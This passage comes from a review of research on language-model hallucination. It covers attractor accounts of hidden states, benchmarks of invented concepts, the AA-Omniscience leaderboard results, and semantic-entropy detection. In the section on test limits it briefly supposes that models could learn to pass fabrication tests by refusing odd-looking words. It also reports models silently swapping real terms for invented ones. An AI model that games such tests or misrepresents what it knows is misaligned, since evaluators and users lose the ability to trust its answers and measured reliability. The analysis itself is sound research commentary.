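Here *L* is the effect of a step that rescales the state, while *A* and *F* measure how strongly attention and the feed-forward part respond to a change in the state. The argument works only if *α* is below 1, but it includes only an assumption that *L* is below 1. With *L* = 0.8 and *A* = *F* = 0.2, *α* is 1.12, so the bound allows the state to move away from the centre.

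Most of the experiments test the simpler claim that right and wrong answers have different hidden states. The researchers averaged the hidden states of right answers and of wrong answers in a training set, then scored each test answer by which average it was closer to. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the wrong answer was ranked as more suspicious than the right one, at each model's best layer.

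| Model | Short factual answers (HaluEval) | Multi-step questions (MuSiQue) | Summaries (HaluEval) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 73 | 91 | 51 | 61 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 98 | 100 | 68 | 74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99 | 100 | 67 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98 | 100 | 66 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 70 | not tested | not tested | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | not tested | not tested | 94 |

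Cherukuri and Varshney conclude that the shape of the basin depends on the task. A question with a single right answer gives a compact basin, while a summary can be right in so many ways that right and wrong states overlap. Misconceptions form several competing basins that are hard to distinguish from the truth. The four smaller models roughly fit this account, but the two larger ones show the opposite pattern, with right and wrong states well separated for misconceptions and poorly separated for short factual answers. The larger models had only 1,000 examples per task, and the 57% could plausibly be anything from 50% to 73%, but a theory of hallucination should hold at least as well for larger models as for smaller ones.

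The perfect scores are suspicious too. Llama 3.2 1B completely separated the right and wrong MuSiQue answers at layer 1, before the state had passed through enough layers to settle. The separation probably came from some surface difference between the two sets of examples.

To test cause and effect, the researchers moved the hidden states of right answers towards the average state of wrong ones, and the estimated probability of hallucination rose. Most of these estimates came from a classifier trained to tell the two groups of states apart, so they would have risen whatever the model went on to write. The researchers also altered states while models were generating text, which is a better test, but they used only five prompts.

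### Easy to corrupt, hard to correct

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) looked for prompts that the same model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed each of 61 prompts 20 times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were right and at least two were wrong. On a prompt about the capital of Myanmar, the model gave Naypyidaw, the right answer, three times and Yangon, the former capital, 17 times.

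Akarlar then used activation patching, which tests whether a particular hidden state affects the output. The experimenter runs the model once and saves its hidden states. During a second run, the experimenter replaces the state at one layer and one token with the saved one and lets the model continue. If the answer changes more often than it does with suitable controls, the saved state contained something that affects the answer. Here the two runs had the same prompt, but one had gone towards the answer Naypyidaw and the other towards Yangon.

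| Patch at the first token after the runs part | Result counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| State from a wrong run into a right run, best layer (20) | Answer becomes wrong | 87.5% (21 of 24) |
| State from a right run into a wrong run, best layer (24) | Answer becomes right | 33.3% (8 of 24) |
| State from a right run of another prompt into a wrong run | Answer becomes right | 12.5% (6 of 48) |
| State from another wrong run of the same prompt | Answer becomes right | 12.5% (3 of 24) |
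| No patch, new sample | Answer is right | 10.4% (5 of 48) |

Averaged over all 28 layers, corruption succeeded 68.5% of the time and correction 16%. Akarlar concludes that wrong answers are stable attractors, easy to enter and hard to leave, while right answers are easily disturbed.

The asymmetry may have a simpler cause. Without patching, the model answered the prompts used in the experiment correctly only 10.4% of the time, so almost any disturbance might make a correct run go wrong. A control would restart correct runs from the same token without changing the hidden state, and count how often they go wrong. Akarlar reports no such control, so it is unknown how much of the 87.5% is due to the patch.

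Akarlar also argues that correcting a wrong answer takes sustained intervention, because patching one token at layer 20 corrected 12.5% of trials, while patching four corrected 33.3%. But in other parts of the paper, the same one-token patch succeeded in 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3% of trials. With 24 trials each time, the results varied as much between repetitions of the one-token patch as between patching one token and four.

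Random sampling can explain why the runs diverge suddenly, which the term "commitment" makes seem more mysterious than it is. Identical prompts give identical probabilities, so the runs can't differ until the model picks a token at random. Once one run has written "Yangon" and the other "Naypyidaw", they are continuing different texts. A model that writes consistent prose will tend to stay with the city it has named, even without an attractor in its hidden states.

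The prompt influences whether a run ends in a wrong answer. Before the model wrote anything, its hidden state predicted how often a prompt would lead to wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.78. But the correlation was −0.05 among prompts about invented things and −0.20 among prompts with a false premise. The hidden state could therefore be used mostly to tell what kind of prompt the model had received, and was little help in identifying the riskier prompts within each kind.

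### No memory to fall into

Liang and colleagues give the opposite explanation for facts a model has never learned. They propose that learned facts have attractors but unlearned ones do not, so the hidden state drifts when the model is asked about an unlearned fact. The output layer, which turns hidden states into token scores, still produces a confident answer. One of the researchers, Risto Miikkulainen, also designed DISCERN.

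They taught Qwen2.5-3B random five-digit codes for 1,600 made-up entities with names like E000836. The training changed only a small set of added weights and, in the main version, used 53 different wordings of the question. For each entity *i*, the researchers averaged the final hidden states over several wordings to get a centre *m*ᵢ. Their distance measure, the margin, is how far a query's state *h* lies from the nearest centre:

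*δ* = minᵢ |*h* − *m*ᵢ|

They compared it with output entropy, the usual measure of how uncertain a model is about its next token:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum runs over the possible digits, each with probability *p*. Entropy is 0 if the model gives one digit a probability of 1, and 3.3 if all ten are equally likely.

| Query | Right answers | Average entropy | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
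| Learned code, wording from training | 100% | 0.00 | 22 |
| Learned code, new wording | 100% | 0.00 | 35 |
| Learned code, but the prompt gives a different one | 32% | 0.11 | 102 |
| Code never learned | 0% | 0.38 | 133 |

Before the training, the model declined to give a code for an entity it did not know, but afterwards it made one up. Over all the test queries, ranking by margin put wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones 99.3% of the time, and ranking by entropy did so 96.8% of the time. The two measures differ much more if a detector has to catch every invented code. A margin threshold could do that without rejecting any correctly recalled code. But about 13% of the invented codes had almost no entropy, so an entropy threshold low enough to catch them also rejected 99.5% of the correctly recalled codes.

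Such confident errors become more common as models grow. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, Qwen2.5's error rate fell from 82% with 0.5 billion parameters to 32% with 14 billion. But the share of errors with entropy below 0.1 rose from 0.3% to 21%, so near-certain wrong answers went from about 0.2% of all questions to about 7%. Liang and colleagues trace this to the gap between the two highest token scores, which training keeps widening. If the gaps on wrong answers follow an exponential distribution with mean *g*, the share above a cut-off *c* is

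exp(−*c*/*g*)

With the fitted cut-off of 5.9, the formula gives a share of 0.1% for the smaller model, which has a mean gap of 0.86, and 14% for the larger model, which has a mean gap of 3.01. Both are below the measured shares, but the formula reproduces the steep rise.

The evidence that the invented codes come from drift is weaker. Of the 60 queries about unlearned entities that the researchers followed, 31 ended in another entity's attractor and 29 never settled. The queries that settled had lower entropy than those that did not (0.16 against 0.44). About half of these errors therefore look like the most common error in Hopfield's network, which is retrieving a real memory that does not match the query.

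A large margin can't prove that there is no attractor, either, because the researchers calculated centres only for facts the model had learned. "Walter, grey" differs from each of the three memories at four units, so its margin on the same distance measure is 4, while a correctly recalled memory has a margin of 0. The margin would be a correct sign that "Walter, grey" is false, yet it is a stable attractor. An invented code could be a spurious state of this kind.

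Some known facts do not have a small margin either. When the model was trained on a single wording, it still recalled all the codes in that wording, but margin no longer separated learned entities from unlearned ones. With the main type of added weights, margin ranked them correctly only 43% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

Liang and colleagues also tested facts that the model had learned in pretraining, using 196 questions about capitals, languages and continents. Margin perfectly separated the 149 right answers from the 47 wrong ones, while entropy ranked them correctly 62% of the time. But the centres came from the facts the model had answered correctly, so a right answer was bound to lie near one of them. When the researchers used only centres from capitals, margin ranked answers about languages correctly 17% of the time. A developer who had a centre for every fact a model knows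 would also have a list of those facts, and could check answers against it. A small network trained to estimate margin from the hidden state did better on the new topics, at 89% for languages and continents together, and might be more useful in practice.

### Knowledge missing and knowledge missed

The accounts partly describe different errors. Qwen2.5-1.5B could name Myanmar's capital but usually didn't, whereas Qwen2.5-3B could not have recalled a code it had never seen. Akarlar describes hallucination in general as a model's failure to recall knowledge it has, but makes an exception for invented things such as the "Krasnov Effect", which have no correct description to recall.

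Liang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They attributed errors on prompts that contradicted a code the model had learned to competition between the two codes, which is similar to Akarlar's account of Naypyidaw and Yangon. Margin was a poor detector of these errors. In 96% of such queries, the nearest centre belonged to the right entity, even though the model gave the right code only about a third of the time.

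The real conflict is over what happens when a model lacks knowledge. Akarlar holds that a hallucination basin captures most runs about invented things, and Cherukuri and Varshney's default state would do the same for any prompt the model can't use. Liang and colleagues say no basin exists in these cases. They disagree partly because they count states differently. Akarlar's model gave a false account of the made-up "Edict of Valstrom" in 19 of 20 completions, and all 19 count as visits to one basin, regardless of what they said the edict declared. Liang's model answered with five digits for each unlearned entity, but the digits usually changed from one entity to the next. A model can very consistently give the same kind of answer while the details change, as ChatGPT did in its replies about Holmen's brother.

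The distances are also compatible, because a hidden state can lie near a model's default and far from every fact the model has learned. None of these researchers measured both distances in the same model. A default that leads to an answer would be harder to reconcile with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seemed to abstain by default.

*Reasoning as Attractor Dynamics* reverses Akarlar's claim about stability. It proposes that correct reasoning lies in wide, stable basins and that hallucinations are narrow and unstable. Its method samples several lines of reasoning and gives more weight to those with lower energy, which raised the score of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 on school mathematics problems from 84.7% to 90.1%. But combining several attempts often helps with such problems anyway, so the improvement is weak evidence for basins. Correct answers may be more stable in mathematics than in questions about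 obscure capitals, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same correct answer.

### What "attractor" meant in 1982

Hopfield's network applies the same rule repeatedly until no unit changes. A transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers and stops whether or not the state has settled. *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out that each layer has its own weights, so the layers do not repeat a single rule. The model reuses its weights for each new token, but each new token changes the text the model works from.

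Liang and colleagues nevertheless call their description "exact, not a metaphor", and offer some evidence. Hopfield's proof requires symmetric connections, so they measured whether any two numbers in the hidden state affect each other equally. On a scale from −1 to 1, the part of attention that reads out content scored 0.59 on average and 0.72 at its peak. The part that determines which positions the model attends to scored about 0. Some of the model therefore behaves rather like a Hopfield network, but partial symmetry in one component doesn't make the proof apply to the whole model.

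Other researchers use the vocabulary more cautiously. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) uses "basin" only as a label for a region of hidden states associated with a certain output, and says it does not intend the classical meaning. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), which studies models that repeatedly process their own output, warns that an apparently stable cluster may be an artefact of sampling or of the prompt's wording. Liang's own results depended heavily on wording, since the separation vanished when training used only one phrasing.

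In the experiment closest to Hopfield's, Liang and colleagues added random noise to the numbers that represent the input tokens. A model trained on many wordings recalled its codes perfectly when the noise was about a quarter as large as the original signal. It was wrong about 6% of the time when the noise was nearly half as large, and failed almost completely when it was 90% as large. The model can thus recall learned facts from a damaged query, much as Hopfield's network recalls memories. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with invented codes. If the same false code kept returning despite the noise, it could reasonably be called a spurious state, but if each disturbance produced a different code, drift would be the better description.

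## Questions about things that do not exist

A question about something that does not exist is the extreme case of sparse knowledge. No training text mentions the thing and every specific claim about it is false, so the only good replies are to deny that it exists or otherwise abstain. Answers to such questions are also easier to mark. A researcher who asks when an obscure battle took place must find the correct date to mark the answer, but any date is wrong if the battle never happened.

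### Sixty thousand invented terms

Jung and Gonen (2026) used this idea in *PHANTOMBENCH* to test 23 language models. Their benchmark contains 36,901 invented technical terms and 25,510 invented names, mostly of events. To make a term, a program joined pieces of two real words, such as "enteric" and "macromolecule", into a blend, "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words of a real term with these blends or with words from other terms, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". To make a name, it attached a distinctive phrase, such as "Intelligent Human", to a common pattern, such as "Methods in". This produced a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human" and a "Battle for Wagner".

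Some of these combinations turned out to be real. The researchers searched for each one in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded any that appeared. This removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates. Of the removed combinations, 3,402 had appeared exactly once, which suggests, by the same reasoning as with singletons, that searching a larger collection would have ruled out more. A later web search flagged 4.6% of a smaller set of 2,260 concepts as existing. Excluding the flagged concepts changed none of the results by more than 1.12 percentage points.

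Two fluent English speakers rated a sample of the invented terms and names alongside rare real concepts. They found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as the real ones. They also found the invented names plausible but less specific than real names, rating them 2.64 out of 5 for specificity against 3.62.

Jung and Gonen asked whether each concept existed, what it meant, when it originated or took place, and where. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified a reply as an abstention if it expressed enough uncertainty, pointed out a problem with the question or asked for context, and as a hallucination if it described the concept as real. On a sample of 120 replies, Gemini agreed with four human annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another.

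### How often the models made something up

Six models answered questions about the whole collection. The table gives the percentage of replies that treated the invented concept as real, averaged over 17 categories.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
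| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 73.3 |

Differences in knowledge can't explain this tenfold range directly, because none of the models knew anything about the concepts. Gemma 3 12B is newer and larger than Gemma 2 9B, but it made up answers more than four times as often. Further training can also change the rate in either direction. Gemma 3 4B made up answers for 90% of invented medical terms, while MedGemma 4B, its medical counterpart, did so for 47%. Specialised training raised Mistral 7B's rate from 67% to 76% in a medical version, and from 64% to 90% on legal terms in a legal version.

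Larger models did not reliably do better either. On the smaller set, averaged over terms, names and all four questions, the rate for Qwen 3 fell from 21% with 1.7 billion parameters to 7% with 14 billion, then rose to 18% with 32 billion. For Llama it rose from 8% with 8 billion parameters to 22% with 70 billion, though the larger Llama is also a later release, so size may not be the only cause. The larger Llama wrongly accepted slightly fewer invented terms as real (11% against 14%), but it explained the meaning of 51% of the invented terms, almost twice as many as the smaller one.

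The models built to reason in writing did badly on everything except the direct question about existence. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, at its low reasoning setting, accepted only 4% of the invented terms as real but supplied a place of origin for 73% of them. At the medium setting the second figure fell to 44%, but this counts only finished answers, and the model finished just a quarter of its answers before reaching the length limit. At the high setting it finished almost none. It is therefore unclear whether more reasoning led the model to invent fewer origins or only prevented it from answering. The researchers also did not compare the same model with and without reasoning, so other differences in training could explain why the reasoning models did worse.

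Models tended to make up more about a nonexistent concept when its name seemed more probable as English or closely resembled a real concept. These correlations were weak, about 0.2, but they had the same sign in all seven models checked.

The type of question mattered more. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning leaves room for many plausible answers, whereas a date or place has to be specific. Another likely reason is that some invented names suggest an answer. Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor could guess what "levamisole dermatitis" would mean if anyone used the term. The name "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" indicates where the festival would be, but not when. Every model in the published comparisons made up places for invented names more often than dates. Guessing from a name is reasonable, but an answer that isn't presented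 as a guess still implies that the festival exists.

Even an abstention may contain an invention. The researchers checked the claims about related subjects in 64 replies that counted as abstentions, and found something false in eleven of the replies. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" had happened, Qwen 3 8B replied that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name, but then described a Delta plane that was briefly grounded in 2017 because of a train derailment near Atlanta's airport.

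### Rare things and invented things

The benchmark would be more useful if models' behaviour on invented concepts, such as entermolecule chemistry, predicted their behaviour on rare real ones, for which a reliable answer is often hard to find. Earlier studies had found that models fabricate more about rarer subjects. To compare invented concepts with rare ones, Jung and Gonen asked eight models the same questions about real concepts that appeared in Dolma no more than 15 times, and about common ones that appeared at least 500 times.

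Across all 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept (term or name), the abstention rate for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for rare concepts and 0.31 with the rate for common ones. The rate for invented concepts therefore accounts for about 60% of the variation in the rate for rare concepts, but only about 9% for common ones. Part of this difference may arise because most of the models seldom abstained on common concepts, which leaves less variation to explain.

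The models also abstained in similar ways. The researchers sorted abstentions into five types:

- expressing uncertainty
- suggesting that the user meant something else
- asking for context
- guessing from the parts of the phrase
- declining to answer the particular question while assuming that the thing exists

They then calculated what share of a model's abstentions would have to change type for two sets to match. The median was 9% between invented and rare concepts and 43% between invented and common ones. The second figure was higher mostly because abstentions about common concepts tended to be of the last type, such as saying that a concept has no particular date.

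This is good evidence that much the same process determines whether a model answers questions about rare and invented concepts. It doesn't show that the answers are wrong equally often, because the comparison measured only whether the models abstained. An answer about an invented term is always false, but an answer about a term that appeared ten times in the training text may be right. To link rarity to confabulation directly, researchers would also have to check whether the answers about rare concepts are correct.

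If a model treats an obscure disease and a made-up one alike, it is probably responding to unfamiliarity rather than to any sign that the second disease doesn't exist. Making it more cautious will then also make it give fewer correct answers about real diseases, much as a higher threshold made Hopfield's network lose real memories. Llama 3.1 8B and the two small Qwen models, which made up the least, also tended to abstain more often on common concepts.

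### A person who answered anyway

People also make up answers when pressed. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026), a non-expert answered 212 questions from memory on subjects including programming, finance, medicine and history. The questions concerned real things, but the participant did not know the answers. Marín identifies three patterns in the responses.

In the first, the person got the facts wrong but kept the vocabulary of the subject, as in the answer with the invented 15% tax on retirement withdrawals. The question was about the Roth IRA, an account whose owners pay tax on money before depositing it and normally pay none when they withdraw it in retirement. The answer also included compulsory withdrawals from age 65.

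In the second pattern, the answer had the usual form of an explanation but the wrong content. The GROUP BY instruction makes a database combine rows with the same value, for example to add up sales by city. The participant described it as a way to divide a query among several computers, but still explained what kind of instruction it was, how it worked and when to use it.

In the third pattern, the participant borrowed a mechanism from a neighbouring subject. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, the participant said that it corrects misfolded proteins, but it actually cuts DNA.

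For comparison, Marín had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same questions. Four embedding programs then measured how similar each false answer was to the right one. An embedding program turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar words and topics get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. The table also includes false answers from HaluEval, a benchmark produced partly with ChatGPT.

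| Source of the false answers | Similarity to the right answer | Right answer closer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 0.72–0.92 | 69–78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86–0.96 | 73–76% |
| HaluEval | 0.10–0.78 | 88–97% |

The ranges cover the four programs, and guessing would score 50% in the last column. Claude's false answers were closer to the truth than the person's, but about equally hard to detect by this method. HaluEval's false answers were far easier to detect, so a detector that does well on that benchmark may do much worse on actual confabulations. The method picked the right answer 88% of the time for general knowledge about how the world works, but 57% of the time for subjects such as programming, where an explanation follows a fixed form.

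The comparison is weaker evidence about how people and machines confabulate than it may appear from the table. The person did not know the answers, whereas Claude had instructions to write something false and probably knew many of the right answers, which it could alter slightly. That alone could explain why its inventions stayed so close to the truth. A fairer comparison would use questions that the model had failed to answer correctly on its own.

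All 212 human answers also came from one English speaker, so the three patterns may partly reflect that person's habits. The participant had to answer every question, so the data show how someone makes things up but not how often people would do so if they could decline. Still, Gemma 3 12B's reply about the Delta Air crash resembles the second pattern. It gave the crash an alternative name, the "North Tarrytown train disaster", and placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and an encyclopedia entry about a real accident would begin with the same kinds of detail.

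### Wrong answers and abstentions in late 2026

Jung and Gonen tested no Claude model and no version of GPT-6, and their newest Google model was Gemini 3.6 Flash. The most useful recent figures for the leading models come from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of real facts by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

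The benchmark has three main measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

These measures show how a model can answer more questions correctly and still invent answers more often when it lacks the correct answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor on 1 September. Together, the accuracy and the hallucination rate give the number of wrong answers per 1,000 questions.

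| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 654 | 220 | 126 | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 672 | 238 | 90 | 72.6% | 43 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy the company had measured up to then. But it also gave full answers to 36 more questions per 1,000 than the older model, and its totals were 18 higher for right answers and 18 higher for wrong ones. With one point off for each error, the gain and the loss cancel out. With three points off, both models would score below zero, and Fable 5.1 would score lower.

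The same results can also give three different "hallucination rates". Fable 5.1 was wrong on 24% of all questions, 26% of the questions it answered in full, and 73% of the questions it didn't get right. A developer's percentage means little unless the developer says which of these rates it is.

OpenAI also changed its own figures on the day it launched GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the launch post first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2% about three hours later. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. The older model's rate was about three times the new one's before the revision and nearly five times after it, which made the improvement look larger. OpenAI said the revised figures were its best estimate of the models' performance.

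The version of Artificial Analysis' independent *AA-Omniscience* benchmark in use before October 2026 ranked GPT-6 Astra first with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. Astra was not among the three most accurate entries, which all scored at least 65%, so it answered no more than about 21% of the questions incorrectly. It gave fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 but ranked higher because it also gave fewer wrong ones.

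In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have hallucination rates of only 4%, but neither is among the top three on net score, where third place has 64. Since they have so few wrong answers to subtract, their accuracy can't be much above 65%. So Fable 5.2 knows considerably more than either Gemini model but is much more likely to give a false answer when it doesn't know.

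Google's figures have changed quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, answered more questions correctly than its rivals but had a hallucination rate even higher than the 81% of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The change in the questions can hardly explain a drop from over 81% to 4%, so a knowledgeable model evidently need not have a high hallucination rate.

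A low rate isn't enough by itself, though. On the older version, the lowest rate of all, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. On the new one, the small LFM3-1.7B comes third with 8%. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would score 0%. Among models with public weights, accuracy rises strongly with size, as Artificial Analysis (2026) noted when it tested Fable 5 in June, so these small models probably have few right answers to give. (The Claude scores need a different caution, because requests that Anthropic's safety system flags go to another Claude model.)

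### What these tests can miss

A question that assumes something exists can make a false answer more likely. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted only 6% of the invented terms when asked directly whether they existed, but it explained the meaning of 42%. So it explained at least 35% of the terms even though it did not confirm they were real when asked directly. The models often have some signal that a term is unfamiliar, but that signal affects the answer less when the question presupposes that the term exists.

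People also tend to accept a question's premise. Someone who hears "Where was that conference held?" normally assumes that there was a conference. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful, so a test that uses such questions measures how readily a model contradicts the user as well as how well it distinguishes what it has learned from what it hasn't. Asking "Does this term actually exist?" doesn't avoid the problem, because "actually" suggests that the answer is no, and a model that denied the existence of everything would get a perfect score on invented terms. Researchers therefore need to ask both kinds of question about real concepts as well, and look for models that answer the questions about real concepts and reject those about invented ones under either wording.

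Models might also learn to pass such tests by refusing to answer questions about odd names. Words such as "Convulorrhea" and "affirmoxy" look made up, and developers could train a model to abstain whenever a question contains a word like that. Jung and Gonen plan to release their program so that others can generate new terms. These would catch a model that had memorised the old list, but not one that had learned to recognise the style. A model that recognised the style would score much better but would still make up a biography for a stranger with an ordinary name.

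Marking replies as either abstentions or hallucinations also hides a different mistake, which is that some models replaced the invented term with a real one without saying so. Asked about "deathinducing excitation", for instance, a model could describe the death-inducing signaling complex, which exists. This is closer to the most common error in a Hopfield network, retrieving a real memory that doesn't match the query, than to invention. A user who doesn't notice the switch will still form a false belief about the term.

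AA-Omniscience has the opposite gap. Its questions have correct answers, so a model never has to reject the premise of a question.

Neither benchmark contains a question like the one Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked about himself. Holmen is a real person whose name is unremarkable to a Norwegian reader, and "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" presupposes only that he exists. PhantomBench includes festivals, elections and train crashes that never happened, but to protect privacy it leaves out the people's names in the general-knowledge collection it draws on.

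## Asking again: repeated questions and agents that keep searching

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen entered his brother's name, ChatGPT's story changed from one attempt to the next. Such changes are evidence that the model was inventing the story, since a model that had learned the brother's life story would presumably have repeated it. The Oxford researchers Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Yarin Gal turned this idea into a measurement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

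### Measuring how much answers vary

Their method asks a model the same question about ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. The simplest version, described in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), uses the formula for a model's uncertainty about its next token, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, with *p* as the share of answers in each group.

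In one of Farquhar's examples, a model is asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The drug targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but the model sometimes answered KRAS G12D. Suppose that of ten sampled answers, six mean G12C, three mean G12D and one names another protein. The entropy is then 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.30 bits.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
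|---|---|
| All G12C, in ten different wordings | 0 |
| Six G12C, three G12D, one other protein | 1.30 |
| Ten different proteins | 3.32 |
| All G12D | 0 |

A method that compared wordings instead of meanings would give the first row the maximum of 3.32, although the model is right every time. Grouping by meaning can also raise a false alarm. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method groups answers only if each implies the other, and "1998" doesn't imply the full date, so it put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

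Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy based on wording. The researchers extended the method to biographies by splitting each one into separate claims, writing questions that each claim would answer, and sampling new answers.

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for wrong answers that change arbitrarily. This excludes errors a model makes consistently, for example because it learned a common misconception. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes confabulated answers as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent.

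### The same wrong answer sixteen times

The last row of the table shows that semantic entropy misses errors the model repeats consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues sampled 15 answers to each question and compared them with the model's most likely answer. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Semantic entropy ranked errors above right answers 82–92% of the time when the errors varied, but only 36–54% of the time when they were self-consistent. It could hardly have done better on self-consistent errors, because 16 matching answers have an entropy of zero and no right answer can score lower.

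Larger models do not make fewer of these self-consistent errors. Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between attempts on a set of science questions, but they made about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. Near-certain invented answers followed a similar trend in Liang's tests of Qwen.

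Asking a different model is more informative than asking the same one again. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each answer and combined classifiers based on the hidden states of both models. This raised the rate of correct rankings for self-consistent errors from 75–86% to 81–93%.

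### Confabulation or semantic illusion?

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim and colleagues (including Gal) call a wrong answer a confabulation only if no change of wording, instructions or sampling produces the right answer or an expression of uncertainty. If any change produces the right answer, they conclude that the model has access to the fact and call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two" although they know the ark was Noah's.

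The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions without access to outside sources. They used 30 paraphrases of each question, five sampling settings and three instructions that asked only for an answer. In a second version of the test, they added an instruction inviting the model to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. The table gives the share of errors of each type, based on ten paraphrases.

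| Type of error | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation: never right, never uncertain | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion: right at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty: never right, uncertain at least once | 2% | 32% |

One extra instruction eliminated about eight in nine confabulations in that category. The models could express uncertainty about most of these questions, but rarely did unless the prompt offered that option.

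The Farquhar and Kim definitions agree on only one of three patterns.

| Answers over many attempts | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| A different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Sometimes wrong, sometimes right | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |

Under the newer definition, even the sotorasib error that Farquhar's team used to explain confabulation is a semantic illusion. The three false birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai seem to fit the middle row, though three attempts are too few to be sure.

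If confabulation means answering where knowledge is missing or out of reach, none of these patterns proves it. A model may repeat a wrong answer because it learned a mistake from its training text, or give a right answer by luck. A model that picks evenly among ten plausible answers has a 96% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 30 independent attempts. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not give the answers away, but that doesn't rule out lucky guesses. For a typical semantic illusion, only 13–17% of the paraphrases produced the right answer.

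They also re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, seven of which rely on some measure of the model's uncertainty. When the model wasn't invited to express doubt, these seven missed about a third of both confabulations and semantic illusions. When it was invited to, they missed 50% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions. The 50% covers only the few confabulations that remained, however, and results varied widely between methods. The seven methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but no more than 4% of the confabulations. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%.

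If a model gives different answers when asked the same question again, that is therefore a good reason to doubt them. Getting the same answer each time is much weaker evidence that it is right, because the model may be repeating an error. Such repeated errors include the ones that are hardest to correct without an outside source.

### Long reasoning about impossible problems

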